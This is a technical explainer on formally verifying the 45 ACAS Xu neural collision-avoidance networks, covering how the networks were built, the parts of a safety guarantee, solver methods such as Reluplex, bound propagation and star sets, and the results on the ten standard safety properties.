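# What verifying neural aircraft collision-avoidance controllers teaches about guarantees for AI agents

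## The collision-avoidance system and the parts of a safety guarantee

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Since 2017 researchers have applied it to small neural networks that steer aircraft, cars and robots. They have focused most on a set of 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network is tiny by present standards and has a narrow job, so researchers can see exactly what a proof about it covers and leaves out. This matters outside aviation because some researchers now want comparable guarantees for AI agents, meaning language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools or acting on software or machines.

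### From written rules to a computed table

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby traffic by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft becomes a threat. The US Congress made it compulsory after midair collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, which together killed 226 people. Engineers wrote its logic by hand as a large set of rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate the time to closest approach and the miss distance. If both are small, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds. It then picks the direction that gives more separation and the gentlest climb or descent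 rate that gives enough.

Pilots do not always react as the rules assume. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb, but the pilot obeyed an air traffic controller and descended, colliding with an aircraft whose pilot was following TCAS. Reversing the second aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later fixed that case, but Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson point out in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (2013) that the rules remained hard to modify and poorly suited to new kinds of sensor.

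ACAS X, the family of successors that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored, drops most of the hand-written logic. Its designers write a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold and a set of penalties, and a computer works out the best advisory for every situation. Together, the model and penalties form a Markov decision process, which consists of states (here the positions and velocities of the two aircraft), actions (the advisories), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a penalty for each step. A near mid-air collision carries a large penalty, an advisory carries a small one, and reversing an advisory adds an extra one.

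Dynamic programming solves such a problem backwards. At the moment of potential collision the costs are known, and the computer works out the costs one step earlier from them, then one step before that, using the rule

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of giving advisory a in state s. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum over the advisories a′ available in s′. The result is a lookup table with one score for each advisory in each state. For an early version that gave vertical advisories, the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

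In simulation, that version had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts. But on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, it gave 38% more advisories than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues traced the excess to the airspace model used in the optimisation. The table was the best policy for that model, which did not explicitly include such approaches.

### Compression into 45 networks

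ACAS Xu extends the approach to unmanned aircraft and adds horizontal turns. The horizontal logic has five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. Seven quantities define a state: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ), and the previous advisory.

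*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full seven-dimensional table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores varied smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states and 600 million scores, which still took over 2 gigabytes. Modern hardware can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the designers wanted a version that would run on older equipment, for which anything under 120 megabytes was small enough. They could not save space by storing only the best advisory for each state, because the system needs the scores to handle imperfect sensor readings. It considers several possible states at once, weights their scores by probability and picks the advisory with the best total.

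The group therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. One network with about 600,000 parameters needed 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size, and chose the same advisory as the table in about 98% of states. But it was fifty times slower than a table lookup, and the system must issue advisories every second with up to 30 intruders present. To reduce the running time, the group divided the table by the 5 previous advisories and 9 values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds) and trained a small network on each of the 45 pieces. Only one of these networks has to run for a given state.

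The first such array had a higher probability of a near mid-air collision than the table, 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ compared with 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ over 10 million simulated encounters. Two changes to the training data lowered the probability to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, but the retrained array produced slightly more reversals than the table.

Verification researchers mostly use a closely related set, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, made into a test case. Each network has five inputs, since τ and the previous advisory have already selected which network runs. Six hidden layers of 50 units follow, and then five output scores, one per advisory. The lowest score wins. (The networks in the 2018 paper have 45 units per layer and the highest score wins, a difference that can trip up anyone comparing the two.) A hidden unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products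 and a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each ReLU passes a positive sum through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so the whole network is a piecewise linear function, which solvers use to analyze it. Each network has 13,305 parameters, counting weights and constants.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with lookup tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of the states where the tables said clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70% of those where the tables called for a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different versions of the table, since the paper's table has nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, whereas the 2018 table had 120 million in all. Still, an average over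 all states is a poor guide to how faithfully the networks copy the tables, because most states need no action and are easy to imitate.

### What the published standard uses

The 45 networks were an early prototype, not the system that the aviation authorities later standardised. Katz and colleagues describe them as a prototype, as do Bak and Tran in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

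Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, specify that system in a 1,810-page document issued as DO-386 and ED-275. Its approval was on the agenda for their joint meeting of 9 September 2020 (RTCA, 2021). According to the published scope of EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), the standard prescribes the algorithms in the programming language Julia and refers to offline tables. Stroeve and Kroon (2025) ran the standard's own software in simulation and report in *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* that it stores its scores as lookup tables totalling 5 gigabytes. Boniol and colleagues also write that the system uses certified tables to make decisions in operation, and they describe the networks as a proposed approximation.

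None of the sources here shows a neural version in service. Research on one continues, and *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores a hybrid design intended for certification. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, discusses what still has to happen before machine learning can enter safety-critical aircraft systems. Some accounts conflate the research with the standard. The International Federation of Airworthiness, for example, writes that "modern implementations" compress the table with deep neural networks, which fits the research literature but not the descriptions of the standard. A proof or a counterexample for the 45 networks is therefore evidence about a research prototype, and it does not transfer to ACAS Xu equipment built to DO-386.

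### One encounter, checked two ways

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are flying almost straight at each other. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead, within about 3.5 degrees of the nose. The aircraft carrying ACAS Xu, called the ownship, flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Katz and colleagues formulated a property that covers exactly this region. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, which means the network must advise some turn.

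Checking that property is open-loop verification, which concerns single outputs of the controller and does not model what happens next. In the cases the property covers, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn begun at once would move the ownship about 22 feet sideways in that time. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, so one will happen whichever advisory the network gives. The network can therefore satisfy the property in every case without preventing any of these near mid-air collisions.

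Closed-loop verification checks the controller together with the aircraft it steers, over many steps. For the same pair of aircraft, it would start with them 60,760 feet apart, at the edge of the system's range and about 31 seconds before they meet. Each second, a network gives an advisory, the ownship turns accordingly, the geometry changes, and the advisory just given determines which network runs next. Verification must prove that no sequence of these advisories brings the aircraft within 500 feet of each other. A controller that passed would never let the aircraft reach the hopeless region in the open-loop property. Bak and Tran call such verification, under all designed operating conditions, "a sort of grand challenge", and their closed-loop analysis of the prototype found collisions.

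### The parts of a guarantee

A claim that a controller is safe combines a specification, the thing verified, an environment model, a checker and the enforcement in use, each of which can fail separately.

The specification states precisely what the system must do or never do, and a property is one checkable statement within it. Specifications often require less than the words people use for them suggest. The head-on property requires a turn but does not say which way, so a network that turned towards an intruder slightly to its left would satisfy it. Ruling out every near mid-air collision is a far stronger requirement, but a system could meet it and still fail in other ways. When Stroeve and Kroon simulated pairs of unmanned aircraft using the standard's guidance, some got stuck turning away from each other and back towards their courses, without reaching their destinations.

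Verification often covers only one component of the system that flies. In the design that Julian and colleagues describe, further adjustments called online costs alter the network's scores before the system chooses an advisory, and the choice also depends on the weighted set of possible states. A theorem about the raw scores of one network therefore does not automatically cover the final advisory. The ACAS Xu standard also includes small optional modifications, such as stretching the geometry to make alerts more or less sensitive, but EUROCAE excludes them from its validation. A manufacturer that adopts one must supply its own safety case.

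A closed-loop proof depends throughout on a model of the environment, which an open-loop proof doesn't need because it doesn't cover the surroundings. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact obedience to advisories, constant speeds and an intruder that never turns. These assumptions make the controller's task easier, which strengthens a finding of collisions, because there is no reason to think a system that fails in ideal conditions is safe in harder ones. The same assumptions weaken a proof of safety, since a proof that holds only for intruders flying straight doesn't cover one that turns. The difference between behaviour in the model and in the world is known as the sim-to-real gap.

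The checker is the method used to decide whether the property holds, and the main distinction is between testing and proof. A million simulated encounters without a collision show only that the controller handled those encounters, while a proof shows that the property holds for every state in a defined set, under the stated assumptions. A network's inputs vary continuously, so no finite set of tests can cover them all. Katz and colleagues made this argument against relying on the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work. A lookup table can be checked completely because every input rounds to one of finitely many entries. Boniol and colleagues do this by converting the tables into binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that give the same advisory as the table for every entry and that a computer can check in full. However, the diagrams keep only the selected advisory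 and lose the scores needed to weight uncertain states.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, meaning a concrete input or starting state that violates the property. That can take impractically long, and if the verifier runs out of time, the property remains undecided. A sound method may also have an unsound implementation. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but acknowledged that because of rounding errors, they could not guarantee that their implementation was sound.

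Enforcement in use covers whether, after the proof, the verified version is the one running, whether anyone carries out its commands, and whether something detects when an assumption stops being true. At Überlingen one crew did not follow the advisory. The pilot of an unmanned aircraft sits on the ground, and Stroeve and Kroon modelled a slow response as a 12-second delay, which includes the radio links and a possible conversation with air traffic control. At the closing speed of the head-on example, the gap between the aircraft would shrink by more than 23,000 feet in that time, over a third of the distance at which the system starts to act. A proof that assumes an instant response would not apply to that flight. An automatic response, which they modelled as a one-second delay, would come much closer to meeting the assumption.

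## How a solver proves a property of a neural network

A property like the head-on one covers infinitely many inputs, but a solver can determine whether it holds in a finite number of steps, because each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network a linear function, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. Each ACAS Xu prototype network has 300 ReLUs, and so at most 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them one by one, so practical methods rule out huge numbers of them at once.

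### The query

A solver checks a property by searching for a violation. Its query is whether region X contains an input whose output violates the property. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property. If one exists, the query is satisfiable, and the solver returns that input as a counterexample. Specifications in the annual competition for these tools also describe counterexamples, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

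For the head-on property, the query consists of the permitted range of each input and four inequalities stating that "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the other four advisories. A counterexample must satisfy all of these constraints at once, so one query is enough. Other properties need more queries. Katz and colleagues also required one network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. This property fails if any of the other four advisories scores lower than the strong right turn, so the solver has four cases to rule out.

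### A worked example

Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the property is that y is at most 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so the property is true, but a solver has to prove this from the weights.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each unit in turn. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x). Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. It doesn't disprove the property either, because no input gives y = 2, which would require x = 1 in the first ReLU and x = −1 in the second. Interval bounds include this impossible case because they ignore that both units depend on the same x.

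Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y ≤ 1. For x from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. The two halves cover every permitted input, so the property holds. The 2019 survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* lists two early tools, MaxSens and ReluVal, that divide the input region in this way.

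If the property were y ≤ 0.8 instead, no amount of splitting would prove it, because it is false. The input x = 1 is a counterexample, since the network outputs y = 1 there. Several tools in the competition therefore start with a quick search for counterexamples and attempt a proof only if they find none.

### Reluplex

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. General-purpose solvers could encode each ReLU as an either-or choice, but they tended to work through the choices one by one, and each ReLU doubled the number of cases. Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an algorithm that delays these choices as long as possible.

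The solver extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound, and keeps a set of equations, each expressing one variable on the left in terms of others on the right. The solver can directly change only the right-hand variables, in a step called an update, and the left-hand variables are then recalculated from the equations. To change a left-hand variable directly, the solver first rearranges an equation to swap it with a right-hand variable, in a step called a pivot. If a left-hand variable is outside its bounds and no right-hand variable can move it toward them while staying within its own bounds, the constraints have no solution.

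Reluplex represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, b for the value before the ReLU and f for the value after it. A finished solution must satisfy f = max(0, b). During the search, the solver allows values that violate this equation and corrects them later, just as simplex temporarily allows variables to be outside their bounds.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the small network from the worked example. Here the query is different and asks whether x can lie between 0 and 1 while y lies between 0.5 and 1. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. A slightly simplified version of the search follows.

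1. Every variable starts at 0. The equations hold, but y is below its lower bound of 0.5.
2. The solver sets y to 0.5. To keep y = f₁ + f₂ true, it pivots and raises f₁ to 0.5.
3. The first pair now disagrees, since b₁ is 0 and f₁ is 0.5. The solver raises b₁ to 0.5.
4. That breaks b₁ = x, so the solver raises x to 0.5.
5. That breaks b₂ = −x, so the solver lowers b₂ to −0.5. The second pair still agrees, because ReLU(−0.5) is 0 and f₂ is 0.

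Everything now holds, and the query is satisfiable with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. The solver never had to choose whether a ReLU was on or off. (The paper describes this network's output as always identical to its input, which is true only when x is not negative. The query stays within that range.)

Repairs alone cannot prove that a query is unsatisfiable, so the solver also relies heavily on bound tightening, which derives narrower ranges for variables from the equations. For example, the original property was that y ≤ 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, so a violation needs y above 1.5. Neither f₁ nor f₂ can exceed 1, so each must be above 0.5, and both ReLUs must be on. Then x and −x must both be above 0.5, which is impossible, so the solver proves the property without a split.

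When repairing pairs and tightening bounds don't produce an answer, Reluplex splits the problem into two branches. Katz and colleagues set it to split on a ReLU after repairing that ReLU's pair five times. One branch assumes the ReLU is on and sets the lower bound of b to 0, and the other assumes it is off and sets the upper bound of b to 0. A branch fails when some variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. The solver then works out which split caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight splits, the solver can undo the last three without exploring their alternatives.

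Reluplex is complete because, in the worst case, it splits on every ReLU, which leaves purely linear problems that simplex can decide.

On the ACAS Xu networks the worst case didn't occur. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, or about 30 out of 300, bound tightening fixed all the others. Thirty ReLUs have about a billion combinations of states, which is far fewer than a tenth of the combinations for all 300. A few splits can fix many other ReLUs because each split narrows the ranges in later layers, and many units there then have inputs that stay on one side of zero. But they observed this on particular networks and properties. The deepest nesting of splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69.

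### Why the problem is NP-complete

We shouldn't expect such savings on every network, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, and no known algorithm solves every instance of one quickly.

Katz and colleagues argued this by translating a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms, and each term is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to find values for the variables that make at least one term true in every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can compute the negation of q as 1 − q, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ as

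c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This gives 1 if any term is true and 0 if all three are false. The network's output is the sum of these values over all n clauses, so it equals n exactly when every clause is true. A solver that could quickly decide, for any network, whether the output can equal a given value could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. One gap involved the network's inputs. They are real numbers, so the construction has to keep them at or near 0 and 1. Otherwise, setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause output 1, whatever the formula, because each clause's three terms add up to 1.5. Katz and colleagues added a constraint to prevent this, but as printed it still allows 0.5.

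The other gap concerned the claim that a computer can check a solution quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed running a violating input through the network to check it, but they gave no limit on how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead check a pattern of on and off states. Fixing the pattern leaves only a linear problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A standard result about linear problems then gives the missing limit on digits.

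By the same argument, the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however large the rest of the network grows. Without such a limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But these results concern the worst case over all possible networks, including ones built to encode logic puzzles, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

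### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Most modern verifiers combine splitting with bound propagation, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). Bound propagation computes guaranteed limits on each unit's value, layer by layer. Its crudest form uses interval bounds. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the tool that came first again in the 2026 competition, uses linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe its core in *Beta-CROWN*.

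Suppose the value z entering a ReLU can lie anywhere from l to u. If that range stays on one side of zero, the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the tool encloses it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1

The tool works backward from the output. It replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the ReLU's weight, then substitutes the previous layer's formula, and repeats these steps until it reaches the inputs. The result is a linear function that bounds the output. Its largest value over a box of inputs is easy to find, because the maximum occurs with each input at one end of its range.

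In the worked example both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, so a single pass proves the property without a split. Interval bounds don't allow this cancellation because they no longer contain x.

The slope α of the lower line can be any value from 0 to 1, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. For a lower bound on y, slopes α₁ and α₂ give y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the true minimum, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. The tool uses the gradient of the bound to improve the slopes step by step. Every allowed slope gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the tool stops early, though it may be looser.

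Even the best slopes sometimes fail. Consider a different network over the same range of x:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The true maximum of y is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the tightest upper bound these lines can give is 0.75, so they cannot prove that y is at most 0.6. The tool then uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into parts, computes new bounds for each, drops the parts where those bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. Here, splitting on the first ReLU is enough. If it is off, y is at most 0. If it is on, the first term is exactly x, and a slope of 0.5 for the second ReLU gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property.

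The procedure ends when the solver has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample in one. A split can divide the range of an input, as in the first worked example, or fix an unstable ReLU, as here. Dividing inputs suits networks with few inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 parts, but for an image classifier with 3,072 inputs it would give 2³⁰⁷². PyRAT, another tool in the competition, divides inputs on small networks and splits ReLUs on larger ones. Either way, the number of parts can grow exponentially, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers tighten the bounds after each split to slow that growth.

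Splitting on a ReLU adds a condition on a value inside the network, such as "this sum is not positive", which ordinary bound propagation cannot use. Wang and colleagues solved this with a second set of adjustable numbers, β. Suppose two inputs a and b each lie between −1 and 1, a split has fixed a + b ≤ 0, and the tool needs an upper bound on a + 2b. Without the condition, the bound is 3. Wherever the condition holds, −β(a + b) is zero or positive for any β ≥ 0, so adding it cannot make the expression smaller. The maximum of a + 2b − β(a + b) is therefore also a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the expression reduces to b, which gives a bound of 1, the exact answer. The tool adjusts β as it does the slopes, and the bound stays valid as long as β is not negative.

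The β values also make the method complete. Some combinations of on and off states cannot occur for any input. The tool cannot detect these combinations from plain linear bounds, so the search may be left with a case it can neither prove nor refute. With β, the bound for an impossible case improves without limit, so the tool can discard it.

Graphics processors suit this method because they can compute bounds for many parts simultaneously. Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers used linear programming, which gives fairly tight bounds but is slow and hard to run on such hardware. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 properties of an image classifier, with a limit of one hour each:

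| Method | Average time | Average number of branches | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 seconds | 1,021 | 36% |
| Beta-CROWN, same rule for choosing splits | 226 seconds | 509,609 | 6% |
| Beta-CROWN, better rule for choosing splits | 118 seconds | 208,018 | 3% |

Beta-CROWN examined about 500 times as many branches as linear programming in a tenth of the time. A better rule for choosing which ReLU to split also roughly halved the time (last row).

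*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) introduced a way to reduce the number of splits by reusing bounds that the tool has already computed. It removes the parts of the input region that a linear bound has already proved safe. In the second example, setting the slope for the second ReLU to 0 gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is at most 0.6 whenever x is at most 0.2, so only inputs above 0.2 remain to be checked. For these the first ReLU is always on, so the bound of 0.5 applies and the proof needs no split. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), that clipping can cut running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

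### Reachability with star sets

A third approach computes the set of all outputs that the network can produce from the input region and checks whether it overlaps the unsafe outputs. This requires a way to store sets of points that a computer can push through the layers cheaply. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues use star sets for this in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. A star consists of a centre c, some direction vectors v₁ to vₘ and a list of linear constraints. It contains every point

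c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ

whose coefficients a₁ to aₘ satisfy the constraints. Multiplying by a layer's weights and adding its constants changes only the centre and the directions, so that step is quick and exact.

The exact method cuts the star in two at an unstable ReLU. It leaves points unchanged where the unit's value is positive or zero, and sets that coordinate to zero where the value is negative. In the first worked example, the input star is x = a, with a between −1 and 1, and the two hidden units receive the pair (a, −a). The first ReLU cuts this star at a = 0. This also fixes the sign of the second unit in each half, so the second ReLU makes no cut. The two resulting stars are (a, 0) for a from 0 to 1 and (0, −a) for a from −1 to 0. Adding the coordinates gives outputs from 0 to 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

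Two ReLUs could have produced four stars, and N ReLUs could produce 2ᴺ, but Tran and colleagues report that the number is usually much smaller. The exact method can also return every counterexample, which is an advantage over a solver that stops at one. The same coefficients describe an input and its output, so constraints that pick out the unsafe outputs also pick out the inputs that cause them. For the false property y ≤ 0.8, the method would return every x above 0.8 and every x below −0.8.

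Tran and colleagues also offer an approximate version that avoids the growth in stars by keeping one star per layer. At each unstable ReLU, it adds a new coefficient for the ReLU's output and three constraints that confine the output to a triangle, instead of cutting the star. The top edge is the same upper line that alpha-beta-CROWN uses. The other two edges require the output to be at least 0 and at least z, whereas a linear-bound method must use a single lower line. The triangle is tighter, but finding the extremes of a star requires solving linear programs. Some tools instead use zonotopes, a simpler kind of star in which each coefficient has an independent range. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a direct formula gives a zonotope's extremes. However, the fit is looser.

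If an approximate star overlaps the unsafe outputs, the overlap may contain only points that the network never produces, so the analysis has neither proved nor disproved the property. Verification tools usually then repeat the analysis more precisely. NNV, the tool that grew out of this work, first runs sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a coarse approximation, then a tighter one, and finally the exact method where possible, until it proves the property or runs out of time. The exact method is often infeasible for very large networks, according to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026). NNV also offers a statistical method that handles large networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

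## What was proved about the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks. They posed eight easy queries to test whether an output could reach a given value, and allowed four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the best of the other solvers solved three. The researchers then used Reluplex to check ten safety properties that describe sensible behaviour in particular situations.

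### Ten properties and their results

| No. | Situation and required output | Networks tested | Result in 2017 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | 394,517 |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Failed on 35, held on 1 | 82,419 for the failures, 463 for the proof |
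| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | Held on all | 28,156 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: some turn | 42 | Held on all | 12,475 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 19,355 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
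| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Failed | 40,102 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 99,634 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 19,944 |

Each property specifies a range for every input and the networks it applies to, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on the other five. The times in the table add up to about ten days.

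Choosing which networks a property should cover takes some knowledge of aviation. Properties 3 and 4 leave out three networks, which are used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds. An intruder as close as these properties assume will pass within nine seconds, so the aircraft has no need to turn. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested both properties on all 45 networks, and each failed on three. Katz and colleagues had already proved them on the other 42, so the failures must be in the three omitted networks, where clear of conflict is a reasonable answer. For each property, 12 of the 42 proofs also cover aircraft with at least 60 seconds of vertical separation left, but whose previous advisory was a turn, so these proofs guarantee a turn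 that the aircraft probably doesn't need.

The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. However, the benchmark networks did not change, and Das and colleagues found a violation of property 8 four years later.

Later tools settled the checks on which Reluplex had timed out. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, which finished all of them. The paper also added five properties. A later tool, Neurify, decided all 178 checks in the enlarged set within an hour each. According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), the property held in 141 checks and failed in 37. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, while property 7 is false. The annual verification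 competition still uses the original ten properties. Kaulen and colleagues report that it allowed 116 seconds for each check in 2025, whereas a proof of property 1 took 2.7 hours on average in 2017.

A good search can find these violations without proving anything. Das and colleagues' sampling method found a counterexample in every case where a verifier had reported one. A gradient-based search in the ReluVal paper did worse. Even with 50 starting points, it found violations in only 24 of 40 cases where they existed.

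A solver cannot detect that someone has given it the wrong region. In the original property 9, the intruder is 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the nose, so a strong left turn leads away from it. The ReluVal paper and Das and colleagues both print property 10's bearing range instead, which puts the intruder on the left, so the required turn would lead toward it. This may be only a misprint, but a solver given the altered property would still check it.

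### The property that failed on 35 networks

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, though it is a weak requirement. It applies when the intruder is more than ten miles away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. In that situation, it requires only that the network not rank "clear of conflict" as the worst of the five advisories.

Katz and colleagues report that this was "later determined to be acceptable behavior", but do not say who determined it. Two of the five authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had helped to design the networks. The stated reason is that the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may receive another turn advisory even when the intruder is far away.

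That explanation is incomplete. A preference for repeating a left turn can explain why that turn scores better than clear of conflict, but a violation means that the right turns score better too. Katz and colleagues had tested property 2 only on networks whose previous advisory was a turn. Das and colleagues found that it fails on 43 of all 45 networks, so it must fail on at least seven of the nine whose previous advisory was clear of conflict. In those networks, a preference for repetition would favour clear of conflict, so it does not explain the violations.

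The behaviour may still be harmless, since an unnecessary turn ten miles from a slow intruder is mostly a nuisance, but people made that judgement after seeing the result. Some judgement is unavoidable, because a counterexample can reveal a fault in either the property or the network. For property 8, the lookup table provided a reference separate from the network, and the network was at fault. For property 2, Katz and colleagues cite no comparison with the table and don't replace the property with a corrected one that the networks could pass or fail. If experts can excuse a failure afterwards, the proofs of the remaining properties are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody decided in advance what would count as failing.

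*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracted candidate properties from one ACAS Xu network, proved them with Reluplex and then showed them to domain experts, who confirmed that one of the properties was valid and new. A property obtained this way describes what the network already does, and it becomes a requirement only if the experts would have asked for it anyway.

Later researchers adopted the formula for property 2 but not the decision to excuse its failures. *SpecRepair* (2021) lists it as a safety property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) treats violations as unsafe and measures how common they are. For one network, it proves that violations make up at least 2.35% of the region. This bound is more informative than a single counterexample, but it cannot show that the violating inputs are dangerous.

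The number of failing networks is uncertain. The ReluVal paper attributes two of the 35 counterexamples to rounding errors in Reluplex, which would leave 33, but later papers count 34. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running its input through the network, but a false proof would be harder to catch because it comes with no input to test.

### Robustness around single points

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the input could change the advisory. A network is locally robust at an input x for a perturbation size δ if it gives the same advisory for every input whose five values are each within δ of those of x. They tested five arbitrary points on one network, with δ set to 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1.

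At three points, Reluplex proved robustness for all five sizes. At the other two, it proved robustness at sizes 0.01 and 0.025, but at each of the three larger sizes it found an input that changed the advisory. That makes 19 proofs and 6 counterexamples. The quickest check took one second and the slowest about four hours.

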